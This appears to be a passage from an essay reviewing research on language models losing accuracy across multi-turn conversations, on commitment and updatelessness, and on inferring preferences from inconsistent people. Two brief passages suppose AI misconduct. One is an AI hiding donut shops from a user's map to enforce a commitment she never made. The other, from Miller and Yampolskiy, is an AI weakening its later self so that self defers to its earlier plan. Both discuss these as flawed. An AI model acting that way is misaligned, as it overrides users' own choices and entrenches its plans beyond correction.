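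The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested newer models, the average loss in accuracy was still 33 per cent, down from 39 per cent. The improvement was largest on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at revising.

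Other tests have mixed results. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on follow-ups, though follow-up questions may be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents improved their answers but didn't eliminate the loss in performance. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well AI assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 was nearly stable as the conversation changed, but most of the openly available models got much worse.

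Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused its failures. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69 to 75 per cent. At these rates, erasing the replies helps only if the model would otherwise fail more than about 22 per cent of the time.

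The effect also depended on the task. Erasing the replies raised scores by 22 points when models had to issue commands to other software, but lowered them by 13 points in programming, perhaps because earlier drafts contained work the model needed. Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and tried erasing one reply at a time. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the result. The reply's position in the conversation made little difference, so a simple rule such as forgetting the oldest replies wouldn't work.

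A model may need help finding the reply that misled it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once told where it is. This research gives some support for letting designers or users undo an agent's early decisions, provided they can tell which ones were wrong.

Failing to revise a plan differs from updatelessness. An updateless agent with a sensible prior would answer 3 hours if it heard nothing about melting and 5 hours if it did, because that policy gives the right answer in both cases. It ignores what it has learned only when this helps it do better in some other possible situation, and in these conversations the model gains nothing elsewhere by insisting on 3 hours. The model isn't a resolute planner either, because it never judged that ignoring the last message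 would be best. It just failed to use new information. These experiments therefore show the harm of losing flexibility, but they aren't evidence against updatelessness.

### What an AI can learn from a person's commitments

An AI that helps people also has to interpret *their* commitments. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presented an early method for this. Standard methods assumed that people choose what they prefer, apart from random errors. A program using these methods would infer that someone who smokes every day prefers to smoke, even if that person wishes to quit.

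In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and stops there. Suppose the cafe is worth 12 to her and the donuts 6, and she divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1+d. At the start, the donuts are 3 steps away and worth 1.5, while the cafe is 5 steps away and worth 2, so she heads for the cafe. At the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the cafe, still 2 steps away, is worth 4, so she stops.

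Alice is a naive planner. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If the detour is 6 steps, the cafe is worth about 1.7 to her at the start, still more than the donuts.

The program of Evans and colleagues works backwards from such walks. It calculates how likely many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, planner types and levels of random error are to produce the observed walk, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable combinations. In one test, a person went to a donut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, while a version that ignored time inconsistency gave donuts as her preference.

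Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's walks after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. This shows that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, though people could be wrong about Alice too.

Beth's detour also takes her towards a noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. An AI that interpreted the detour as a commitment to avoid donuts might hide donut shops from her map, when it should have told her that the noodle shop was closed.

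Even when someone has clearly committed herself, the commitment may not reflect what she really wants. She may have misjudged herself, like many of John's savers, or she may have learned something since. In Thoma's example of the woman who asks for an epidural during labour, the later preference may be the better guide. The program can't represent such a discovery, because it treats the underlying preferences as fixed and changes only their discounted values. An AI that enforced the early commitment exactly would also take away the person's chance to break it.

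Language models face a similar problem when a user's first message is incomplete. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models get lost because they misjudge what the user intends, not because they lack ability. It reports that a method aimed at these misjudgments substantially reduced the drop in performance. Laban suspects that performance would drop more with users who change their minds than with his simulated users, who always want the same thing and only reveal it gradually.

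### Predicting oneself and knowing the world

In Evans and colleagues' model, an agent's ability to predict its own choices is separate from the accuracy of its beliefs about the world. Beth, for example, can know exactly what she would do outside a donut shop and still walk to a closed noodle shop because she thinks it is open. This distinction applies to AI agents even where the lessons about temptation don't. An AI agent can predict its own behaviour well and still misjudge how much it doesn't know.

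Binding can even make the mistake harder to notice. An agent that enforces its policy exactly will predict its own behaviour perfectly even if the policy is bad, so the accuracy of those predictions isn't evidence that it considered the right possibilities when it chose the policy.

Miller and Yampolskiy encounter this limit when they discuss an AI that weakens its later self so that it will defer to the earlier self's plan. The method fails if the later self will face more kinds of situations than the earlier self can give instructions for. The later self would then have to improvise with reduced intelligence.

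Current models also have trouble keeping their stated beliefs consistent. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes a test of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Even the best models score well below the maximum on this test, although Claude Fable 5 answers almost every DTBench question correctly. If a model gives A a probability of 30 per cent and "A and B" 40 per cent, no single prior matches its answers, so "the policy that is best by its prior" isn't yet well defined for it.
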